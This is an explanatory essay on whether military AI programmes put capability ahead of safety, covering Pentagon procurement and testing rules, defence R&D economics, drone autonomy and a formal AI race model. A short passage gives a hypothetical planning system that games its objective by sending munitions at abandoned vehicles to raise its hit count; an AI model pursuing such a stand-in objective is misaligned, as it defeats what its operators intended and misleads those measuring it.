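# Do military programmes put AI capability ahead of safety and constraint?

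## The programmes, the criteria and what counts as a priority

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in drone footage, steering an aircraft or summarising intelligence reports. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, DART, a program that the American military fielded in the 1990s to plan the movement of people and supplies. According to the paper, AI became a strategic priority only in 2017, when the United States started Project Maven, an effort to automate the analysis of drone and satellite images, and China published a national plan for AI.

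Critics argue that military AI programmes reward performance and speed and leave safety and limits on behaviour for later. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that the American military is adopting AI faster while cutting back the offices that test weapons and assess harm to civilians. Some people in the industry see the opposite danger. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analytics company Palantir, has blamed regulation and bureaucracy for a loss of Western deterrence against China. The dispute is hard to settle because "military AI" covers very different products and "safety" covers several criteria.

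### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once an operator has activated it. A loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds or is given a target to dive on, is autonomous only if its software picks the target. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft is one of the American programmes that build more autonomy into aircraft. It is a fleet of AI-enabled drones that would fly beside crewed squadrons, with forecast spending of $8.9 billion from 2025 to 2029.

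A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Project Maven is the best-known example. The Maven Smart System combines many of the military's data sources and helps army units choose targets, and Toh and Ayoub put planned spending on it at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which process intercepted communications and images for targeting, are also decision-support systems. A person decides whether to strike, but may come to defer to the software.

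Armed forces also buy general-purpose language models from companies. These are foundation models, trained on very large datasets to do many kinds of work. In July 2025 the American military engaged OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototype software agents on their models, under agreements worth up to $800 million in total. Such models come from a civilian market, and their makers may limit how they are used. One product can also fall into more than one category. In a $100 million contest for drone-swarm control that opened in January 2026, one successful entry would use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for machines.

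Most of the public evidence on all this is American, and a few American bodies recur in it:

- The Pentagon is the United States Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Defense Budget* (2026).
- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI and also issues guidance on how to test it.
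- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for early, high-risk research.
- The operational test office is the Secretary of Defense's senior adviser on operational testing, as Alexander (2023) describes it in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the programmes for Congress.

### From requirement to use

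A military programme traditionally begins with a requirement, in which a service states what it lacks and what a new system must do. The requirement includes figures for range, endurance and accuracy. It can also include a safety criterion, such as the longest time a drone may take to obey an order to abort. Testers later have less reason to measure anything the requirement leaves out.

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth abolished JCIDS, the system that validated requirements across the services, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process*. A new joint process replaced it, under a manual that SC Media dates to January 2026. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* also replaces the analysis of alternatives, a study that compares possible solutions before a programme starts, with experiments and demonstrations.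 A demonstration may reveal a hazard sooner than a paper study would, but only if somebody decides to look for it. Congress has told the GAO to compare at least three joint requirements from the old process with three from the new one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. Lawmakers were particularly worried about joint programmes and bottom-up innovation, not safety.

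In its fiscal 2026 budget, the administration asked for a combined $295.3 billion in discretionary funding for procurement and "research, development, test and evaluation". Safety spending in the budget covers hours on a test range, salaries for safety engineers and spare vehicles that testers can destroy. As the name of the research heading suggests, a single total can include money for both building a system and checking it.

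The Pentagon's long-standing system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, sets out methods for finding, ranking and reducing hazards. It binds a company when the contract calls for it, and if the contract names no specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. A programme office can therefore buy a thorough safety effort or a minimal one under the same standard. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes a September 2023 amendment that added reducing civilian harm to the requirements that engineers should identify, write into the specification and pass down to subcontractors.

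Many AI purchases now run through "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form of contract that Congress created to attract companies outside the defence industry. Spending on these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. The exemptions they list concern prices, competition and intellectual property. None forbids strict safety terms, so those terms depend largely on what the Pentagon and the company negotiate. A company supplying a language model can also use the contract to try to keep its own limits on use, though the Pentagon can refuse them.

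Testing has two main parts. In developmental tests, engineers check a design against its specification while they can still change it. In operational tests, ordinary units use the system under realistic conditions, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for such tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A test can include a safety criterion through its choice of conditions (jamming, decoys, bad weather, civilians near the target) and its rule about which results count as a failure. The Pentagon's research office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of how the system will perform in untried conditions than it would be for a mechanical fuze.

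The official who approves a system decides whether to accept its remaining risk. *MIL-STD-882E* defines risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability, and "acceptable" risk as whatever the responsible official is willing to accept without further mitigation. Approval therefore reflects an official's judgement, and that official may have accepted a high risk for a pressing reason. Once the system is in service, commanders decide where and against what to use it. Safety criteria then apply through training, rules of engagement and monitoring, and through new tests whenever an update changes how the software behaves.

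Programmes do not always follow this order. Maven began as a pilot and only later became what the Pentagon calls a programme of record, with its own long-term funding. A company trains a commercial language model before any officer writes a requirement for it, so the military has no say in the training and can apply its safety criteria only in the contract, in testing or in use.

### Six criteria and one munition

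Arguments about military AI often shift between the following criteria. The example of a hypothetical loitering munition that hunts for armoured vehicles helps to distinguish them.

| Criterion | Meaning | What the munition must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do | Hit the intended vehicle in a larger share of its attacks |
| Reliability | How consistently a system does what its builders intended, including in conditions outside its tests | Perform in dust and rain as it did on the range |
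| Safety | Freedom from unintended harm to operators, friendly forces, civilians or anyone else | Disarm and come down on empty ground when jamming cuts its link |
| Constraint | A limit on what a system may do or what people may use it for, whether from law, policy, contract, design or training | Be unable to fire at a hospital |
| Alignment | The degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives that people meant it to pursue | Serve the commander's objective and not a stand-in for it, such as the number of hits |
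| Friendliness | An older and stronger criterion: a highly capable AI should have goals that are good for people in general, not only for its operator | Fly only missions from a planning system whose goals fit human interests |

If engineers improve the target recogniser so that the munition hits 80 vehicles in 100 trials instead of 60, its capability has increased. The munition is still unsafe if it flies on after losing its link and attacks the nearest object that resembles a tank. A different model might disarm itself every time it loses its link but hit only 20 vehicles in 100 trials, which would make it safe but nearly useless.

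The two criteria can also conflict. Suppose the enemy jams 30 of every 100 flights. A munition that shuts down when jammed hits nothing on those 30 flights. One that flies on might hit 15 more of the intended vehicles and 3 unintended targets. An evaluator who counts only hits will choose the munition that flies on, and an enemy who knows about the shutdown will jam more. This is why *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk with a weapon that never engages a target.

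Constraints built into a munition can fail. If the builders store a map of hospitals in it, false position signals could make its software place a hospital two kilometres away when the munition is directly above it. Mishra and colleagues mention systems that look for the visual symbols on humanitarian sites and can pause an attack. Smoke or rubble covering the symbols might defeat such a system. Even a constraint that never fails covers only the cases its designers thought of, so a munition that cannot fire at a hospital can still crash into a market.

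A reliable system can still produce bad results. If the munition is programmed to attack any tracked vehicle and does so on every flight, it is reliable, but it endangers farmers with tracked tractors. Alignment means that the objective in the software matches the one people intended. A planning system that has learned to raise the hit count by sending munitions against abandoned vehicles is misaligned, even if it does so very consistently.

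Friendliness applies to a highly capable system that plans, and it is a much harder test than alignment. It makes little sense as a property of the munition, which has no goals beyond the next target. A planner that carries out a commander's wish to shell a town is aligned with the commander, but it is not friendly, because it harms the people who live there. A friendly planner could still send out a munition with a faulty fuze.

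Official documents cover only part of this range. *MIL-STD-882E* defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, which no weapon could satisfy if the definition were read literally. The standard can still apply to weapons because it counts harm as a mishap only if it is unintentional, except for harm to the environment. A deliberate strike on the wrong people for the wrong reasons is therefore not a mishap, and only a constraint could prevent it. The amendment that Hales describes widened the standard somewhat to include civilian harm from military operations generally. Under the Pentagon plan behind the amendment, safety reviews were to consider features such as an abort after launch and an adjustable explosive yield. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the Department of Defense restates in its weapons directive, come closest to alignment in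 calling for "governable" systems, which people must be able to disengage or switch off if they show unintended behaviour. The directive's glossary has no entry for alignment or friendliness. A critic who says that the Pentagon neglects friendliness is applying a criterion that its weapons rules do not set, whereas neglect of safety would be a failure by its own standard.

In the safety standard, system safety means achieving acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". Any engineer who builds something useful works under such limits, so the phrase alone doesn't show that programmes put safety last. It also doesn't specify how much effectiveness, time or money a programme will give up to lower a risk, which one can learn only by looking at what programmes do.

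### Signs of a priority

Total spending is among the weakest evidence of a programme's priorities, though it is the most tempting to use. Suppose the munition programme spends $90 million on airframes, seekers and warheads and $10 million on trials and safety engineering. That ratio proves very little, because every munition needs its own airframe, while engineers write the abort software once. A programme can also spend less on safety than on capability and still require it, just as a car maker spends more on engines than on brakes but sells no car without brakes. Some purchases improve both capability and safety, since a sharper camera raises the hit rate and lowers the chance of mistaking a bus for a troop carrier.

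How a programme uses its next dollar or its next post is better evidence of its priorities. If trials have shown that the munition misbehaves under jamming and the manager spends a spare million dollars on more airframes, capability has come first. Cuts are informative in the same way, because they show whether a programme that has to shrink loses testers or developers. Published figures are seldom detailed enough to show these choices. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in 2026, but Toh and Ayoub point out that the sum covers far more than the AI in those systems and leaves out AI elsewhere in the budget.

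Another sign of a programme's priorities is what it measures and reports. Officials can defend a number to Congress and promote people for improving it, and a quality that nobody measures is easier to neglect. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for an augmented-reality headset. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that programme officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it in the field. The next year, a congressman disclosed that most soldiers who used it had reported at least one physical impairment from it. A very large programme could therefore run without a basic measure of its effect on its users, though poor management would explain the gap just as well as a deliberate preference would.

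It also matters whether a criterion can stop a programme or is only advice. The rules on autonomous weapons require some systems to pass a review by senior officials. The Pentagon's ethical principles are not legally binding unless officials make them so through a directive or a contract. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, turned the principles into guidelines with worksheets for vendors. Its own review in 2022 found that companies tended to leave out sensitive information or even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and in 2025 it took the guidelines off its website. Even a mandatory review may still do little if its standard is low or if nothing has ever failed it.

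The strongest evidence of a programme's priorities comes from cases where it cannot meet two criteria at once and has to give one up. Waivers show in advance which one officials expect to give up. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, which leaves autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to other rules, allows safety practices to give way to operations. It requires impact assessments and testing for "high-impact" uses, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive those steps if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers last for a year at a time, with no limit on renewals. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still considering how to revise the memorandum.

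A waiver clause does not by itself show that a programme puts capability ahead of safety, since any organisation that must act in emergencies needs some way around its own procedures. It would be stronger evidence if a manager could drop a safety feature to meet a delivery date more easily than he could accept a later delivery or a lower hit rate for the sake of the feature. Outsiders can rarely check this. Under the memorandum, agencies must keep an inventory of their high-impact uses but need not show it to Congress or the public.

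## Whether defence money speeds up AI

A military programme can put capability first and still have little effect on AI in general if the technology would have advanced just as fast without it. Defence money could speed AI up in four ways. Armed forces pay for research through grants and prizes. They buy products, which gives companies revenue and a reason to invest. They may also offer data and computing power that companies would struggle to get elsewhere. Finally, a government that depends on a company's AI for defence has a reason to oppose laws that would slow the company down.

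### DARPA's grants and prizes

The Pentagon was arguably the first major investor in AI, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). Its most ambitious early effort was DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983, when American officials feared that Japan would take the lead in computing. DARPA planned to spend about $1 billion over ten years on "machine intelligence". The money paid for new computer architectures, gallium arsenide chips and one showpiece for each of three services, according to a review in the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", the Navy software for managing battles, and the Army robotic vehicles.

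The three showpiece applications were meant to drive the underlying research. A self-driving vehicle has to interpret images from its cameras, which requires fast computers, which in turn require better chips. DARPA also used progress towards the applications to guide and evaluate the programme, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The original plan set targets such as understanding speech in real time with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

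DARPA had spent more than $1 billion on the programme by 1993, and the defence magazine War on the Rocks calls its end a "collapse". Some of the work continued afterwards. Carnegie Mellon University started building its Navlab robot vehicles with the programme's money in the 1980s, and a later model steered itself most of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego. The standard history, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), also covers the Connection Machine, an early computer that ran thousands of simple processors at once. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, since the same researchers might have found other sponsors.

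Admirers of DARPA also point to DART, a 1990s logistics program. By 1995 its savings had supposedly matched everything the agency had spent on AI in the previous thirty years. If true, that would make the research a good bargain for the military, but it wouldn't show whether AI advanced any faster.

DARPA's driverless-vehicle races are a better example of defence money speeding up AI. In March 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the winner of a race across the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. None of the 15 finalists completed the route. The best vehicle covered 7.5 miles before it got stuck on a rock, according to R&D World (2025). DARPA announced a second race the next day and doubled the prize. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's "Stanley" won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. DARPA aimed to speed up the development of vehicle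 technology that the military could use, according to its *Grand Challenge*.

A prize has an advantage over a grant because the sponsor pays only for success. DARPA (2014) reports that 195 teams entered the second race, so the prize attracted far more work than its $2 million could have bought. DARPA credits the races with triggering major advances in autonomous ground vehicles, but it is judging its own programme, and some of the improvement between the races may have come from better computers and sensors that would have arrived anyway. Still, progress was quick, from 7.5 miles to 132 in nineteen months.

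The civilian car industry probably gained more from the races than the army did. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started Google's driverless-car project, which became Waymo. By contrast, two decades after the races, the vast majority of the unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats in the war in Ukraine are far from autonomous, according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

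Grants can also change the direction of research without increasing the amount of it. Widder and colleagues collected 7,187 Pentagon documents from 2007 to 2023 inviting researchers to apply for funding, and read a selection closely. A fellowship for "blue sky" research, for example, defined basic research as work with no specific application in mind, but then required it to relate to long-term national security needs. This gives applicants a reason to choose problems the military cares about. The documents record what officials hoped to fund, but researchers may have done something quite different once they had the money. Still, universities can depend heavily on the Pentagon, which provides 42 percent of Carnegie Mellon's research funding.

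### What economists have measured

Economists have asked whether defence research money adds to private research or replaces it. Defence money could replace private research if skilled people are scarce. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can design a certain kind of chip, and the government hires 200 of them for a military project. Unless more engineers become available, companies have 200 fewer, and total research has not grown. Public money could also increase private research, by paying for a laboratory that makes a company's other projects profitable or by producing knowledge that other companies can use.

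*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tested whether public defence research money increases private research, using data on 26 industries in the rich countries of the OECD over 23 years and on French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments may give research money to industries that are already growing, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the study used only the changes in funding that could be predicted from national defence budgets. Suppose aerospace always receives 40 percent of a country's defence research money and textiles receive 1 percent. If a terrorist attack leads the government to add $1 billion, the method predicts $400 million more for aerospace and $10 million more for textiles. The attack had nothing to do with either industry's prospects, so if private research then grows faster in aerospace, the public money is a plausible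 cause.

In simplified form, the study estimated

ln(private research) = α × ln(government-funded research in the previous year) + other factors,

where "ln" is the natural logarithm and α is an elasticity, the percentage change in private research that follows a 1 percent change in public research. The other factors include output and the fixed differences between industries and countries. If public money replaced private money, α would be negative. The preferred estimate was 0.518, so 10 percent more public research brings about 5 percent more private research. Moretti and colleagues kept a range of 5 to 6 percent in the version they published in 2025.

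The $3,026 million that the United States spent on defence research in aerospace in 2002 would have led companies to spend another $1,948 million of their own on research, or about 64 cents per public dollar. Private research also rose in other countries. American funding for chemical research, for example, raised private chemical research in Germany. A country that funds military research to get ahead of its rivals may therefore also help some foreign companies.

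The effect on productivity was much smaller. Moretti and colleagues estimate that the one-third increase in American defence research after the attacks of September 2001 raised annual productivity growth by 0.005 of a percentage point. They caution that they did not compare defence research with other kinds of public research.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, made that comparison, but only for the United States. They searched the budgets of five agencies since the Second World War, including the Pentagon, NASA and the National Institutes of Health, for large changes in research funding that neither the state of the economy nor earlier plans seemed to explain. They followed the economy for up to 15 years after each change. Their main measure was total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital.

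An increase in non-defence research that raised the government's research capital by 1 percent eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the yearly return at 140 to 210 percent. Their elasticity of 0.11 gives a rough check on this figure. It means that 1 percent more government research capital raises output by 0.11 percent. That capital averaged 6.6 percent of GDP, so an extra dollar of it would raise output by about 0.11 ÷ 0.066, or $1.67, every year.

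Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence of a lasting gain in productivity from defence research. Companies spent more on research after defence funding increased, but the rise later reversed. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy may stop knowledge from spreading, and that defence money goes mostly to development and product improvement, whereas non-defence money favours basic research. The second explanation fits the Pentagon's budget, where basic and applied research together made up less than 10 percent of research and development spending in 2022, according to figures that Widder and colleagues cite.

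The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Moretti and colleagues mainly measure whether companies spend more on research one year later, while Fieldhouse and Mertens mainly measure whether the whole economy is more productive a decade later. Companies could easily spend more on research that never pays off outside the defence industry. Fieldhouse and Mertens could also have missed the small productivity gain that Moretti and colleagues report, because their own estimates for defence are very imprecise. They even allow that defence research might pay off after more than 15 years. The real disagreement is over how long companies keep up their extra research. Moretti and colleagues compare industries and countries, which is better for isolating the cause, while Fieldhouse and Mertens study the whole American economy, which can pick up benefits and costs that spread from one industry to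 another.

How the military awards money may also matter more than how much it spends. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied US Air Force awards to small businesses. In "Conventional" competitions, the Air Force named the product it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also held "Open" competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

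Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the companies ranked above a cutoff won. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so later differences between them are probably effects of the award. The main sample covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. An Open award raised the chance of a later military contract outside the small-business programme by 11.4 percentage points, against a sample average of about 17 percent. It raised the chance of venture capital investment by 12 points, against an average of about 7 percent, and led to more patents. A Conventional award had none of these effects and only made a company more likely to win another small-business award.

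Howell and colleagues conclude that openness itself encourages innovation, and that the result is not just due to younger companies entering the Open competitions. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to Conventional ones, and Conventional awards on less specific topics did increase patenting. The average effect that Moretti and colleagues found could therefore combine programmes that achieve a great deal with others that achieve almost nothing.

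None of these studies isolates AI, and most of their data come from conditions different from those in AI today. Public money draws in private research when companies cannot afford the fixed costs or cannot borrow. Neither is an obvious problem for the largest AI companies, which have huge budgets of their own. People who can train the most advanced models are also scarce, so military projects might take them from civilian ones. The effect on general-purpose AI is therefore likely to be weaker than the average for defence research. A start-up making drone software, which may need a first customer to attract investors, is much more like the companies in the Air Force study.

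### Military budgets and private investment

The Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for autonomy in fiscal 2026 is small compared with what the largest technology companies spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is about 54 times the Pentagon's request.

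| Pentagon figure | Amount | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Request for AI research, development, testing and evaluation, 2024 (Widder and colleagues) | $1.8 billion | 0.2% |
| Prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, July 2025, at most (Toh and Ayoub) | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| Request for autonomy and autonomous systems, 2026 (Toh and Ayoub) | $13.4 billion | 1.8% |
| Request for "sovereign AI infrastructure", 2027 (Steckler) | $4.2 billion | 0.6% |

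The comparison is crude. The $13.4 billion is only a loose measure of military spending on AI, and some intelligence spending is secret. The companies' total covers buildings and equipment, some of which are not for AI, and leaves out most of what they spend on researchers' salaries. The $4.2 billion for infrastructure was only a request, part of a record $1.5 trillion defence request for 2027, and Congress had not approved it as of August 2026.

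Military spending on AI has also grown, nearly tripling from 2022 to 2023, according to a figure Widder and colleagues cite. Toh and Ayoub estimate that programmes for autonomous systems and for surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost a total of more than $75 billion over several years. Even if the Pentagon asked for five times its 2026 autonomy request in a single year, that would be only about 9 percent of what the four companies planned to spend.

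A ratio of totals also can't show the effect of additional spending. DARPA's $2 million prize may have done more for driverless vehicles than a much larger sum would do for language models now. A few billion dollars could matter a great deal if they paid for something that no company would fund, such as navigation for a drone in a valley where signals are jammed. The ratio does suggest that general-purpose models would lose little of their funding if the Pentagon stopped paying. In 1983 there was far less private money for AI, and a billion-dollar military programme could influence much of the field.

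### Purchases, data and political protection

Purchases have a stronger effect on companies that specialise in defence. Anduril, founded in 2017, got its first federal contract in 2019 through one of the Air Force's Open competitions. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts from the Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command, according to Howell and colleagues. Government spending has also attracted investors. Venture capital for defence technology grew from $7 billion a year a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025, Steckler reports. Some of that growth surely reflects the war in Ukraine and general enthusiasm for AI, but investors in a weapons company are betting that a government will buy its products.

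But buying in bulk does not guarantee speed. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, mostly Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major reason for the shortfall. The military services funded the programme from their existing budgets and insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Replicator has since moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division under Special Operations Command.

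Companies might also want military data, but much of it is in poor condition. The manager of an Army project to supply AI said in 2024 that the data was scattered and unlabelled. An official on the Navy's AI task force said the service captured "miniscule percentages" of what its warships produce. Waymo's latest dataset, by comparison, covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. Combat footage is more valuable to a company that builds target recognition, because it has no civilian substitute, but it would presumably add little to a general-purpose language model.

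Companies mostly supply computing power to the military, rather than the reverse. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, according to Toh and Ayoub. The companies gain a large customer, but they already had the computers or the means to build them. This might change if the government built "sovereign" data centres and let companies train models in them.

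Political protection could matter even when a company earns little from the military. President Trump's AI Action Plan presents AI as vital to American military strength, and its first provision concerns removing red tape. Steckler suggests that the White House could cite national security to speed up permits for data centres, which local opposition has delayed. Toh and Ayoub argue that industry leaders have gained influence over how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees products they sell.

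This evidence is suggestive at best. An administration that dislikes regulation might remove red tape for commercial reasons and mention defence because it is persuasive. Stronger evidence would be a civilian safety rule that officials dropped or weakened because it would hurt a military supplier. Military work can also create political trouble for a company. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its part in Project Maven, and Google soon announced that it would not renew the contract. The company kept its ban on AI for weapons until 2025.

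### The abilities that weapons need

Even if defence money speeds up autonomous weapons, it may not speed up the general-purpose models that worry people most. That depends on whether the two need the same abilities.

A small drone's weight and battery limit the chip it can use to recognise objects. The best detection models that run on such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler, and models that reason about a scene take far longer than combat allows. The drone may also have to tell a destroyed vehicle from a working one through smoke, or avoid mistaking a plywood decoy for a real target. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

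General-purpose models have improved largely through more data and more computing power, both of which a small drone lacks. Work on shrinking models can still be useful elsewhere, for example to phone companies, which also want software that runs on a small battery. But phone companies can fund this work themselves, and a smaller copy of an existing model does not extend what the best models can do. Research on resisting deception looks more promising, because a model that decoys cannot fool would also be more reliable in civilian use.

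Navigation under jamming is more specialised. A drone that loses its satellite signal can estimate its position from its own movements or compare what its camera sees with stored images. Cameras work badly in poor visibility and fast-changing surroundings, and combining several sensors adds weight and uses power. The military gain can still be large. Steckler cites a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that reached their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The methods could help a delivery drone or a farm robot, but they have no obvious use in a language model that writes software.

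Some military solutions to radio jamming involve no AI. Ukrainian units, for example, fly some drones on fibre-optic cables, which carry the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed by radio. A defence ministry that wants its drones to hit more targets might sensibly spend its money on cable rather than AI.

Swarm coordination is the ability closest to current work on general-purpose AI, since software agents also divide up tasks and exchange messages. But a drone swarm has to keep formation while an enemy disrupts its radio links, whereas software agents usually communicate over working networks and struggle with planning and mistakes. Swarms are still immature and operate under at least one pilot's control. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone company, called the state of swarming "overstated".

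Progress seems to pass more readily from general-purpose AI to weapons than the other way. Russian and Ukrainian drones have both carried Nvidia's commercial Jetson processors. Developers are also trying to combine language models with cameras so that a drone can reason about what it sees, although these systems are still largely limited to simulations and demonstrations. Military money can sometimes create civilian technology, as the Grand Challenges did when they helped to create driverless cars. But even excellent machine vision does not give a system the ability to write computer programs or plan a company's finances. Spending on autonomous weapons is therefore more likely to speed up progress in robotics than in language models.

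### Commercial AI in military hands

Many people now think that armed forces mainly adopt AI that companies have developed for civilians. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) describes AI as "predominantly funded and advanced by commercial industry for civilian applications". Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. If he is right, defence contracts give these companies an additional market for technology they were already building.

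Project Maven fits that view. It relied mainly on computer vision, an older kind of AI, until the military added general-purpose models. According to Steckler, a US intelligence official said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. The figures don't measure whether the targets were chosen correctly, and the official's agency runs part of Maven. Even so, a civilian model apparently made a large difference to a military system.

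Military demand has probably accelerated the development of AI for drones, even though it has had little influence on the design of large language models. The Fourth Law sells a $300 guidance module that helps a drone reach its target, and Ukrainian start-ups have built software that keeps a drone on course after it loses contact with its pilot. These companies use commercial chips, but they developed their products for war and improved them at the front. Steckler points out that American weapons have used the basic concepts, such as automatic target recognition and terminal guidance, for decades. The main change is that they have become cheap and common.

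Military AI also faces obstacles after a working product exists. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. He draws on his own service, existing research and interviews with officials, soldiers and people in the defence industry. The study uses autonomous drones as its main example and does not measure how much delay each obstacle causes. Software should have fewer industrial problems than drones because it doesn't need parts such as motors or batteries.

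His best example is the Army's attempt, begun in 2014, to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle, so some units went to war without their Shadows. The Army nevertheless continued until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars. More money would have bought more drones that the crews did not want. In another case, during fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain delayed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

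Steckler warns that without changes in culture and bureaucracy, higher spending could even make matters worse by pushing the Pentagon to buy immature technology or fall back on the expensive systems it already knows. He expects that a total war with a country such as China would remove most of the obstacles, because political resistance and caution would fade. He expects factories and missing components to still limit production.

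Defence money can produce results quickly when the product is simple and the customer knows what it wants. In the summer of 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone whose design it had copied from Iran's Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later.

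## Whether rivalry makes states trade safety for speed

Steckler expects that a total war with China would speed up military AI, partly because caution would fade. A common argument is that arms races have a similar effect in peacetime. According to this argument, the first state to get a powerful technology gains a large advantage over its rivals, and safety work delays getting it. Each state fears that its rival will skip this work, so each skips some of it, even though both would prefer that neither did.

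Senior American officials accept much of this argument. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Hegseth considers moving slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, according to the national-security publication Lawfare. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind unacceptable.

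### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the best-known formal version of the argument. In its model, several teams race to build the first true AI, on the assumption that this AI will transform the world. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as planned and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

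A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two states know each other's capability, their enmity is 0.5, and one leads by 0.1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its rival can win by choosing slightly less than 0.5. Winning is then worth nearly 0.5 to the rival, while losing is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. So the rival cuts its safety, the leader cuts its own to stay ahead, and this continues until the leader's safety falls to 0.2. The rival would then need a safety level below 0.1 to win, and winning would be worth less than the 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 it gets by losing. The leader therefore wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

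The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it chooses complete safety. Greater enmity reduces safety. If enmity rises to 1, the state with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

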